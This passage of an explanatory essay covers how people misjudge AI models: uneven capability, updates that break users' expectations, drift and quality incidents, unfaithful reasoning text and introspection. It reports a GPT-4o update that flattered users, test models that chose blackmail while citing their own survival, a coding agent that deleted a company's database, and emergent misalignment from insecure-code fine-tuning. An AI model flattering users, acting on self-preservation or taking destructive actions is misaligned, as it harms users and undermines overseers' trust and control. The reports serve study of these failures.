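In Gans's full model, the pylons are placed at random, with an average of λ per unit of length (this λ is unrelated to projection). The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap of average length 2/λ, because long gaps take up more room. Gans measures error by the expected squared distance between the AI's answer and the right one, which averages one sixth of the gap's length. The user's expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the error for a gap of average length. Someone who can't see the gaps should rely on the AI only if they can tolerate an error that large.

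Gans argues that unevenness survives as models improve. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters, and the user still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones. This holds for relative unevenness, but the user with a 6-meter limit can now cross safely because no span exceeds 4 meters. Scaling up a model can therefore remove the failures that matter to one user while leaving those that matter to someone with a stricter limit. A user who can see the pylons benefits even from the original bridge, by crossing only the short spans. Gans shows that learning where the pylons are from experience can be slow, especially when tasks differ in many ways.

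Gans's formula assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. Everyday requests probably cluster where training data is plentiful, so people who make only those would encounter fewer long gaps than the formula implies. They would then learn little from their good experience about how the model handles an unusual task. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate the size of the gaps in any real model.

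### Do these findings hold for newer models?

All of the experiments described so far used old models, so their error rates don't describe current systems. The strongest model that either Vafa and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues tested was GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The consultant study appeared in a journal in March 2026, but Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) dates the working paper to September 2023.

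The findings about people depend less on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with what people find hard, and they would have expected this however ChatGPT performed. But how much this belief harms their decisions does depend on performance. If the AI in the delegation task had solved 95% of both kinds of problem, using it for everything would have been the best choice, and people who project human difficulty onto AI would have made that choice for a bad reason. Zhou and colleagues' finding that people overlook errors is harder to separate from the models tested, because a newer model may make errors that are easier or harder to spot.

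People who use the ability model treat success on a very hard problem as the best evidence that an AI system will solve easier ones. As AI systems solve harder problems, they should therefore become more confident about easy tasks, including any that the systems still get wrong. None of these studies tested this prediction with a model from 2025 or 2026.

The closest recent test of projection gave mixed results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, which the researchers placed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams so that the findings wouldn't depend on how good a particular model was. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

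More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. But participants bid an average of $0.23 after seeing errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of $0.05. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than errors on hard ones did.

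Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an AI system that is unlike a person as long as they can see where it fails. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to notice. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw ChatGPT attempt only one problem before revising their predictions, so they had little to base them on except their ideas about people. People may therefore rely on projection mainly when they can't see a pattern. This explanation has limits, however, because in the delegation experiment a third of the Morgan group still chose AI for everything after 60 decisions.

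Most evidence about newer models concerns similarity. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that overlap in wording was a better predictor than similarity of meaning of how models would extend their answers to new cases. People who consider two questions alike because they mean the same thing could therefore expect too much of a model. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who learned an invented verb applied its grammatical pattern almost without exception, while language models did consistently worse in passive sentences than in active ones. Someone who had checked only active sentences would have overestimated the models.

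Researchers can make the same mistake when they use language models in place of human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a close match with human responses on one task can lead them to expect the model to generalize to related tasks as a person would.

Asking a model what people find hard doesn't solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that even leading models misjudged how difficult test questions would be for students, generally underestimating it, and that larger models were not reliably better. Which tasks are hard for models is a separate question, but the result means that a user can't count on a model to relate human difficulty to model difficulty.

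Users could instead consult a published list of what AI can and can't do, but such lists quickly go out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares people with AI on several tests, but some of its AI scores were already old when it appeared in July 2026. It takes the AI score for ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, from a 2025 paper. It also uses a 2023 score for GAIA, a test of AI assistants, though it notes that AI agents have improved since.

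## When the model is updated and the user's theory is not

An update can make someone's theory of a model out of date even when the new version is better overall. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps accepting its advice about them.

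The update has moved the system's error boundary. Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users could rely on by its compatibility:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right).

The score is 1 if the new version makes no new errors, and 0 if it fails on everything the old version got right. An update that scores 1 is safe for every user, because the new version is still right wherever they were right to trust the old one. An update with a lower score can still be safe for a user who already checks all the cases where the new errors occur.

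### A better model and a worse team

Suppose a user gives a model 100 cases. The old version gets 80 right, and the user has learned which 20 it gets wrong, so they check and fix those. Together, the user and model get all 100 right. The new version gets 90 right, but only 72 of the 80 that the old version got right. The user keeps checking the same 20 cases.

| Cases | Old version right | New version right | User checks | Team right after the update |
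|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 the user trusts | 80 | 72 | No | 72 |
| The 20 the user checks | 0 | 18 | Yes | 20 |
| All 100 | 80 | 90 | | 92 |

The team misses eight new errors and scores 92. Compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 90%. This update is not unusual. The new version fails on a tenth of each group, as one would expect if its errors were unrelated to the old ones.

The user's theory predicts that the model will fail on the old 20 cases and succeed on the other 80. Before the update, the theory was right about all 100. Now it is right about 74, even though the model has become 10 points more accurate. The theory is wrong about the 18 cases the update fixed and the eight where the update introduced errors.

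The same update would raise the score of a person who never checked anything from 80 to 90. The user who had learned the old error boundary and relied on it loses points. If that user learns the new boundary, they can score 100 again by checking only ten cases.

The user may not realize that their theory needs revising. The cases they check used to be wrong every time and are now right 18 times out of 20, while the new errors are among the cases they don't check, so the update looks to them like a great improvement. If they decide checking is no longer worth the trouble, the team's score falls again, from 92 to 90.

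### Marvin and the blue squares

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with an online game. Participants labeled box-like objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer worked out for them and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so someone who always accepted would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, participants had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so nobody could get better at the task itself.

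Halfway through 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. One group received a compatible update. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group received an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously labeled correctly. The compatible update improved the team's performance, but teams with the incompatible one performed worse than those with no update until participants learned the new boundary.

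After each object, participants learned whether they had been right. The doctor in the earlier example would have to wait weeks to find out whether a patient came back, so relearning would probably take much longer outside the game.

The researchers also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained two types of model to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The version with more data performed better in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. In the worst case, the new version got wrong 60% of what the old one had got right. Most real updates probably involve a smaller change than this, so these scores may be lower than usual.

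### Drift in language models

Companies often change a language model and keep its name. Version drift is the resulting change in how the service behaves. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and better at questions that require several facts. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

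Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that it showed a change in behavior, which is different from a loss of ability. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, and a model that calls every number prime would get a perfect score on that test. The figures above come from a revised version that included composites. If half of the numbers were prime, a model would score about 50% by always giving the same answer, so the objection may well explain the June result, but it doesn't explain the 84% in March.

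The critics also pointed out that the researchers had counted code as a failure if it would not run exactly as GPT-4 returned it. The June version often put formatting marks around code that might have been correct. This update would have broken a program that ran GPT-4's replies automatically, but a programmer who copied the code out by hand would hardly have noticed it.

Drift is also hard to separate from chance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when they asked again. Chance affects compatibility scores too. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly on each run would score only 90% for compatibility with itself. Researchers need to run the old version twice to know how much of a low score comes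 from the update.

Later studies suggest that drift continued after the 2023 models. The same paper describes how Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same both times, but in long conversations the proportions of harmful and helpful behavior had flipped. But the paper also notes that none of the drift studies it reviews reports the smallest change its method could detect.

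### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

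OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. In its early assessment, the company believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. The company's test sets covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. A small number of ordinary users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial had gone well.

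The trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI had trained the model to earn approval and then used approval as evidence that the training had worked. Users also rate replies before some of the harm appears. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad business plan may be pleased with the reply for months. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

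OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users who had learned that ChatGPT would point out the flaws in a plan had no warning that it no longer did. When the new version praised their plan, they would naturally conclude that the plan was good.

### Three faults and a theory about saving money

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Some accused the company of cutting quality on purpose to save money. Anthropic addressed this accusation directly, as Willison noted in *Anthropic status* (2025). In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, the company confirmed that quality had fallen but attributed this to bugs, and said that it never intentionally degrades its models because of demand or for other reasons.

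Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped:

- From August 5, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at the peak on August 31.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or errors into code.
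- Also from August 25, a change to the software that picks each token exposed a hidden bug, which sometimes removed the likeliest token from consideration.

The first fault affected people unevenly because once the system had sent someone's request to the wrong server, it was likely to send their next messages there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. So two colleagues could compare notes and honestly disagree about whether Claude had changed.

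The users were right that answers had become worse and that something on Anthropic's side was responsible. The first fault became much more common after August 29, when Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers. Users who suspected that busy servers meant worse answers could easily have taken this as support for their theory about saving money. But the theory doesn't explain the symptoms well, since a company gains nothing by putting Thai characters into English replies. The symptoms are better evidence for Anthropic's account than its denial is, because outsiders can't check a company's intentions.

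Anthropic's tests had not detected the problem. They were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the faults appeared.

### A deliberate change in 2026

Similar complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 had a different explanation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, attributes them partly to a deliberate decision. On March 4, the company lowered from high to medium the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, to shorten long waits and help people stay within their usage limits. In its internal tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort.

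Two other changes followed. One was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, but a bug deleted it again at every turn, so the model repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The other, an instruction to keep replies short, passed several weeks of testing before a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

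Anthropic again wrote that "We never intentionally degrade our models". That can be true of the models, because none of these changes altered the weights. But the company had knowingly made the product reason less by default, so someone who said in March that Anthropic had traded quality for speed was correct. The accusation had fitted the evidence badly in 2025, but six months later it was partly right.

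The company had explained the new default in a message inside the product, and later added notices and an easier way to change the setting. Most users stayed on medium, so disclosure did little to change their behavior, although many noticed the results. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that the head of Claude Code had responded to the controversy by citing the new default and an earlier change that let the model decide how much to reason. Ten days later, a second Fortune (2026) article described canceled subscriptions and users who felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. One senior AI executive had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. These complaints are compatible with Anthropic's tests, since a setting that makes little difference to most tasks can still matter a great deal to people who mainly do the hardest ones.

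OpenAI had a comparable episode in September 2026. The Chinese news site Sina (2026) reported that after users complained about the quality of GPT-6 Astra, the product lead for OpenAI's coding tool Codex said the team had worked with some of them and had found and fixed several defects.

### What a felt change in quality can show

In each of these cases users noticed a real change, but the cases became known because the change was real. People also feel that a model has become worse when it hasn't changed. Suppose someone makes 20 requests a day and the model gets each one right with a probability of 90%. They will usually see about two failures a day, but by chance alone they will see five or more on about 4% of days, or roughly once in a working month. Among 10,000 such users, more than 400 will see that many failures on an average day, and some of them will complain online. Anthropic reported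 that in March 2026 it had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

One person's experience is also too small a sample to reveal a modest decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 87% by the usual statistical standard, a user would need to count successes over about 1,800 requests before the change and another 1,800 after it. At 20 requests a day, that would take three months on each side, but the instruction to keep replies short was in force for four days.

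A new and distinctive symptom, such as a few Chinese characters in an English reply from a model that has never produced any, is much better evidence of a fault than a week of disappointing answers. Repeating an old request several times and comparing the replies with saved ones also helps, because it rules out the possibility that the user's tasks have become harder. Reports from other people are more useful if they noticed the problem independently than if they went looking for it after reading a complaint.

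Users can sometimes work out where a problem is. The 2026 changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. A developer who got good answers through the API and poor ones in Claude Code could have concluded that the product had changed and the model had not. But users can't tell from such a comparison why a company made a change, or whether it was intentional.

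Not noticing a change is even weaker evidence. The user in the 100-case example noticed only improvement, and the people who tried the flattering GPT-4o liked it.

### How much is compatibility worth?

Updates are also how companies repair faults. OpenAI and Anthropic ended all of these episodes by changing the product again. New users have no theory that an update could make wrong, and people who never check a model's answers benefit from every gain in accuracy. A company that froze its model to protect experienced users would leave everyone else with the model's known errors.

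Developers can instead train for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance.

Dissonance is the ordinary loss counted only on examples that the old version got right, so training penalizes new errors more heavily than old ones. The developer chooses λ, and setting it to zero makes training optimize only for accuracy. In all three tasks, the researchers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but pushing it close to 1 reduced accuracy considerably more. Training the new version to imitate the old one worked less well, partly because the new version could copy the old one's mistakes.

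A more accurate update that disrupts users' habits is more worthwhile the longer the version stays in use. In the 100-case example, suppose the developer could release a fully compatible version that gets 85 cases right instead of 90. The user's old habit of checking 20 cases would catch all 15 errors. With the more accurate version, the same habit misses eight errors in every 100 cases until the user learns where that version fails. After that, the more accurate version is better because the user has to check 10 cases instead of 15.

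If a missed error is as bad as ten checks, and the user takes 100 cases to learn either boundary, the more accurate version at first sets them back by the equivalent of 80 checks, then saves them the equivalent of five checks per 100 cases. The user needs another 1,600 cases to make up the loss. If the company releases another incompatible update before then, this user ends up worse off, even though each version is more accurate than the last.

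Compatibility is harder to calculate for a chatbot, because the measure assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. The flattering version of GPT-4o could have had a perfect compatibility score on mathematics and coding questions.

Companies can also help users revise their theories. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users can replace compatibility, since updates may come too often for people to keep relearning, and a new error boundary may be too complicated to describe. They also consider showing users the model's confidence in each answer, but this would help only if confidence matched accuracy, and often it doesn't. Companies can also keep the old version available for a while so that users can choose when to switch. They then have to run and maintain both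 versions, and users who stay with the old one keep its errors.

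## When the model explains itself

People also build theories of a language model from what it writes about itself. Many models produce reasoning text, a series of steps written before the answer, and any chatbot will give a reason for an earlier answer if asked. Readers also judge an explanation by its tone and length, since a person who explains something fully and confidently often knows the subject.

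### Which sentence made the difference?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell how the steps in a reasoning text depend on one another. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote reasoning text for 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. The model always picked the likeliest token, so only the deletion could change the result. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as an influence on the later one if the new version had a clearly different meaning.

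They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people with university degrees. Each question showed the text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence.

In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. The target sentence states that each sprint is 60 meters. In paraphrase, the options were:

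- A: James is doing sprints.
- B: He runs three sprints three times a week, each of 60 meters.
- C: Let me break this down step by step.
- D: First, let's understand the components.

The answer is C, although B looks right because it contains the number. Without B, the model can still find the 60 meters in the original question. Without C, it considers what to find first instead of stating the length.

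Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People with a technical background did no better than others. The most popular answer was right on 40% of all questions, and still only 40% of the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed. (The abstract gives 42% for these, but the results section gives 40%.) Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's text and 21% for Qwen3's. The below-chance score for Qwen3 suggests that readers' ideas about its text led them to the wrong sentences, but with about 25 questions per model, a few unusual questions could explain it.

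### Is deleting a sentence a fair test?

The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting what deleting a sentence will do. It shows that they misunderstand how the model reasons only if deletion reveals what the model used, which is doubtful when the same information appears twice. Sentence B counts as having no influence under this test, but the model may well have taken the number from B when it was there. The test also measures only the effect on the next sentence. Both models solved all of these problems, so James's total would probably have been 540 meters either way, and overlooking C matters little to someone who reads the text to check the total.

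Editing can also leave a model with text it would not have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that models often restate deleted content later. Sentences the researchers wrote and inserted into the reasoning also affected models' decisions much less than sentences the model had generated at that point. The researchers recommend resampling, which means having the model continue many times from the same point and comparing the outcomes.

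*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used resampling on 20 reasoning texts that one model wrote for hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. This fits the sprint example, where C announced a plan. But when the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. A plan can determine which calculation the model does, and the calculation then produces the number, so which matters more depends on the measure.

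Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by its advantage:

advantage = chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance before it.

While working on a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which did not change its chance of reaching the correct answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader could not have told from the wording which sentence mattered. In a small model's reasoning text, only about 2% of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points, and language models did poorly at identifying those steps from the text.

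The other 98% of steps may still affect the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found that a different small model used most of the steps it wrote. They gave it chains of lookups among invented names. Where the model had written an intermediate name, they replaced its activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) with those for another name. The final answer changed to the one implied by the new name in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they made the replacement at a random place. The two findings are compatible because a calculation that the model was bound to do has no advantage, but the model may still need its result.

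Editing the name in the text itself changed the answer in 88.2% of cases, so text edits may exaggerate how much a model relies on a step. Reliance also varied between models. In an even smaller model, the share of steps whose content carried into the answer fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

Reading a model's reasoning more carefully may not help much. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on models' activations to identify which reasoning steps a model needed. The classifier was right at least 80% of the time, while a strong language model that read only the text was right at most 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

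### Causes that the text leaves out

A reasoning text may not mention what pushed the model toward its answer. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice problems in which a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain option, made a model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each problem, they chose a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied more and more of it into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had biased many small choices in the reasoning, and a reader would have seen only arguments for the wrong option.

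A model's stated reason may also have little effect on what it does. The same researchers examined a test scenario in which four models resorted to blackmail. Some of the reasoning texts included statements that the model's survival came before ethics. Removing these statements hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. These results don't rule out self-preservation as a cause, because the scenario that prompted the statements was still in the context.

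Readers may also give too much credit to the checking that often comes near the end of a model's reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models typically settle on an answer well before the reasoning ends, often in a single step. Stopping them there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. The later steps may add little support for the answer, although a real check that finds no error would also leave it unchanged.

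### Long answers and confident wording

Even a short explanation can give a false impression of what a model knows. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Participants read ordinary explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

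For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions probably contributed. The researchers had picked questions across a range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and readers had no reason to expect so many errors. But this can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that was measured only by whether they trusted the right answers more.

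In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer ones made readers more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, they found that readers judged the answers more accurately. So the theory that a hesitant answer is less reliable can work, provided the developer makes the model's wording depend on its confidence.

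Confident wording can also make people less likely to notice errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgment about a picture and a short story, together with the reasoning behind it. In many cases, the researchers had added an error to the reasoning. People reported an error 40.5% of the time when the wording was confident and 50.4% when it was hesitant, but their ratings of trust hardly differed. Wording made the most difference for missing steps, which people noticed only 39% of the time overall. Missing steps were also the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six models.

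### Asking the model why

When a user asks a chatbot why it did something, the model produces its reply like any other text, by continuing the conversation. The reply may be a guess made after the fact. The model has learned from many human explanations what a plausible reason sounds like, and ordinary training doesn't compare its stated reasons with the calculation behind its earlier answer. A confession may be a guess too, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database in 2025 and then wrote that it had panicked.

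Suppose a chatbot recommends a hotel and, when asked why, replies that the hotel is close to the station. Another model could read the same conversation and give the same reason, although it had no part in the recommendation. Sometimes the model also lacks a record of its earlier reasoning. A Claude Code bug in early 2026 deleted old reasoning at every turn, so if a user asked about an earlier action, the model could only have reconstructed its reasons.

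A model may be able to do better than guess, because it can draw on its earlier activations as well as the words. A plausible reply doesn't show whether it has done so. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added the activation pattern for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's own activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Some models detected the injection before the concept had affected their writing, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so in about 20% of trials, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*.

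*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extended the test to models with public weights. Macar, one of its authors, reports that these models detected injected concepts at modest rates and never reported one that wasn't there. Models that had only been pretrained could not do this. If a model detects 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm, we can trust it when it reports one. But a "no" is weak evidence, because when half of the trials contain an injection, it lowers the chance of one only from 50% to 44%.

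The reply also depends on how someone asks. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model. By default, the model answered that nothing had been injected, although its activations contained clear signs of detection. When it was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it correctly reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points. A user who believed the default answer would have wrongly concluded that the model had no access to its earlier states.

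These experiments refute the theory that a model can never report anything about its own workings. But they involve a single planted concept and usually a question that tells the model what to look for. They don't show that a chatbot can accurately report why it chose one hotel over another, a choice that may depend on many influences at once.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can feel that they understand a system when they have only seen an explanation of it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a similar effect with everyday devices. They asked people how well they understood things such as zippers and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how each one worked. Afterward, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and suggested that people mistake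 what they can see of a device for knowledge of how it works.

Reasoning text could easily produce the same illusion, because every step is visible. The participants in the deletion experiment had to use their understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil's did, and their expectations didn't predict how well they did. But nobody asked them to rate their understanding before and after, so the experiment doesn't test the illusion directly.

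In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Some participants also saw the model's reasoning text, while others saw an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. When asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, participants said yes 56.5% of the time for the reasoning text and 83% of the time for the argument, even though the model that wrote the argument had not produced the answer.

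A feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to how well someone can check an answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested 50 people and found that the reasoning formats they preferred could lead them to see errors in correct reasoning, or to trust an answer and be less willing to verify it.

### Checking reasoning text against behavior

Reasoning text is still worth reading. In *State over Tokens* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and others accept that it is an important part of the process that leads to the answer, though not a faithful explanation of that process. A reader can also judge the argument without any theory of the model. If the text contains 60 × 9 = 450, the reader has good reason to distrust the total.

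Palod and colleagues' results support this more than their abstract suggests. Participants who saw reasoning text accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 60% for those who saw only the answer, and both groups accepted 54% of the wrong ones. Yet they say in the abstract that reasoning text makes people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. Participants who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, these differences are uncertain.

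A user can test whether a stated reason affected an answer by treating it as a prediction. If a chatbot recommended a hotel because it was close to the station, moving the hotel across town in the description should sometimes change the recommendation. The user can try this several times in new conversations, changing nothing else. If the recommendation never changes, distance probably had little to do with it. If it does change, the reason is useful for predicting similar cases, though other factors may also have affected the answer. Researchers can similarly score explanations by whether they improve people's predictions.

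This kind of check can also reveal a cause that the text never mentions. In the experiments with hints, comparing answers with and without the professor's remark showed its effect, but someone has to suspect the remark before removing it. Users of commercial products have more difficulty because, as Palod and colleagues note, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead of the original reasoning text. A step missing from the screen may still have been in the reasoning.

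## What researchers and developers expected and what happened

Researchers and professional programmers may not be better than most users at predicting how AI systems will behave under new conditions, even though they know far more about them. The best evidence comes from expectations that people recorded before they could know the result, because someone who already knows a result can easily believe they would have predicted it. Surprise reported afterwards is weak evidence, since researchers have a reason to present their findings as unexpected.

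### Training a model to write insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the researchers first published in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained a security flaw but no warning about it. In one example, the code copied a file as requested but also let anyone on the computer change it.

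A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code did so more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as intended. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it wrote that humans should be enslaved, and it advised a bored user to look for expired pills in the medicine cabinet. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they went against human values, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior that results from training a model on a narrow task.

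Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The researchers also compared the model with a jailbroken one, which developers or attackers have trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

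The team discovered the effect by accident. In an earlier project, they had asked models trained on insecure code whether they knew their code was unsafe. They also asked the models how well they were aligned with human values, and the models gave themselves low scores. The researchers then checked whether those scores were accurate.

### What researchers expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Participants read a long list of possible results that mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, announced that participants had found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans (quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*). In an interview recorded in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment,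 evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called the exercise "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

Mixing the real results with invented ones was a good precaution, because participants could not tell which answer would make them look wise. But neither description gives the number of participants or their ratings. People might find most items on such a list surprising, so it is hard to know how much the real results stood out without the ratings of the invented ones. Participants also rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so the survey can't show how far wrong they were. It supports the claim that these researchers did not expect the result, but it is not enough to estimate how many experts would have expected it.

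After the announcement, some people on Twitter said the result was obvious. One argued that a model deliberately trained to undermine human interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans replied by citing the survey. Another commenter, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably, but was still surprised by the result. The prediction was right, but it was general enough that it would also have been right if the model had become unusually polite.

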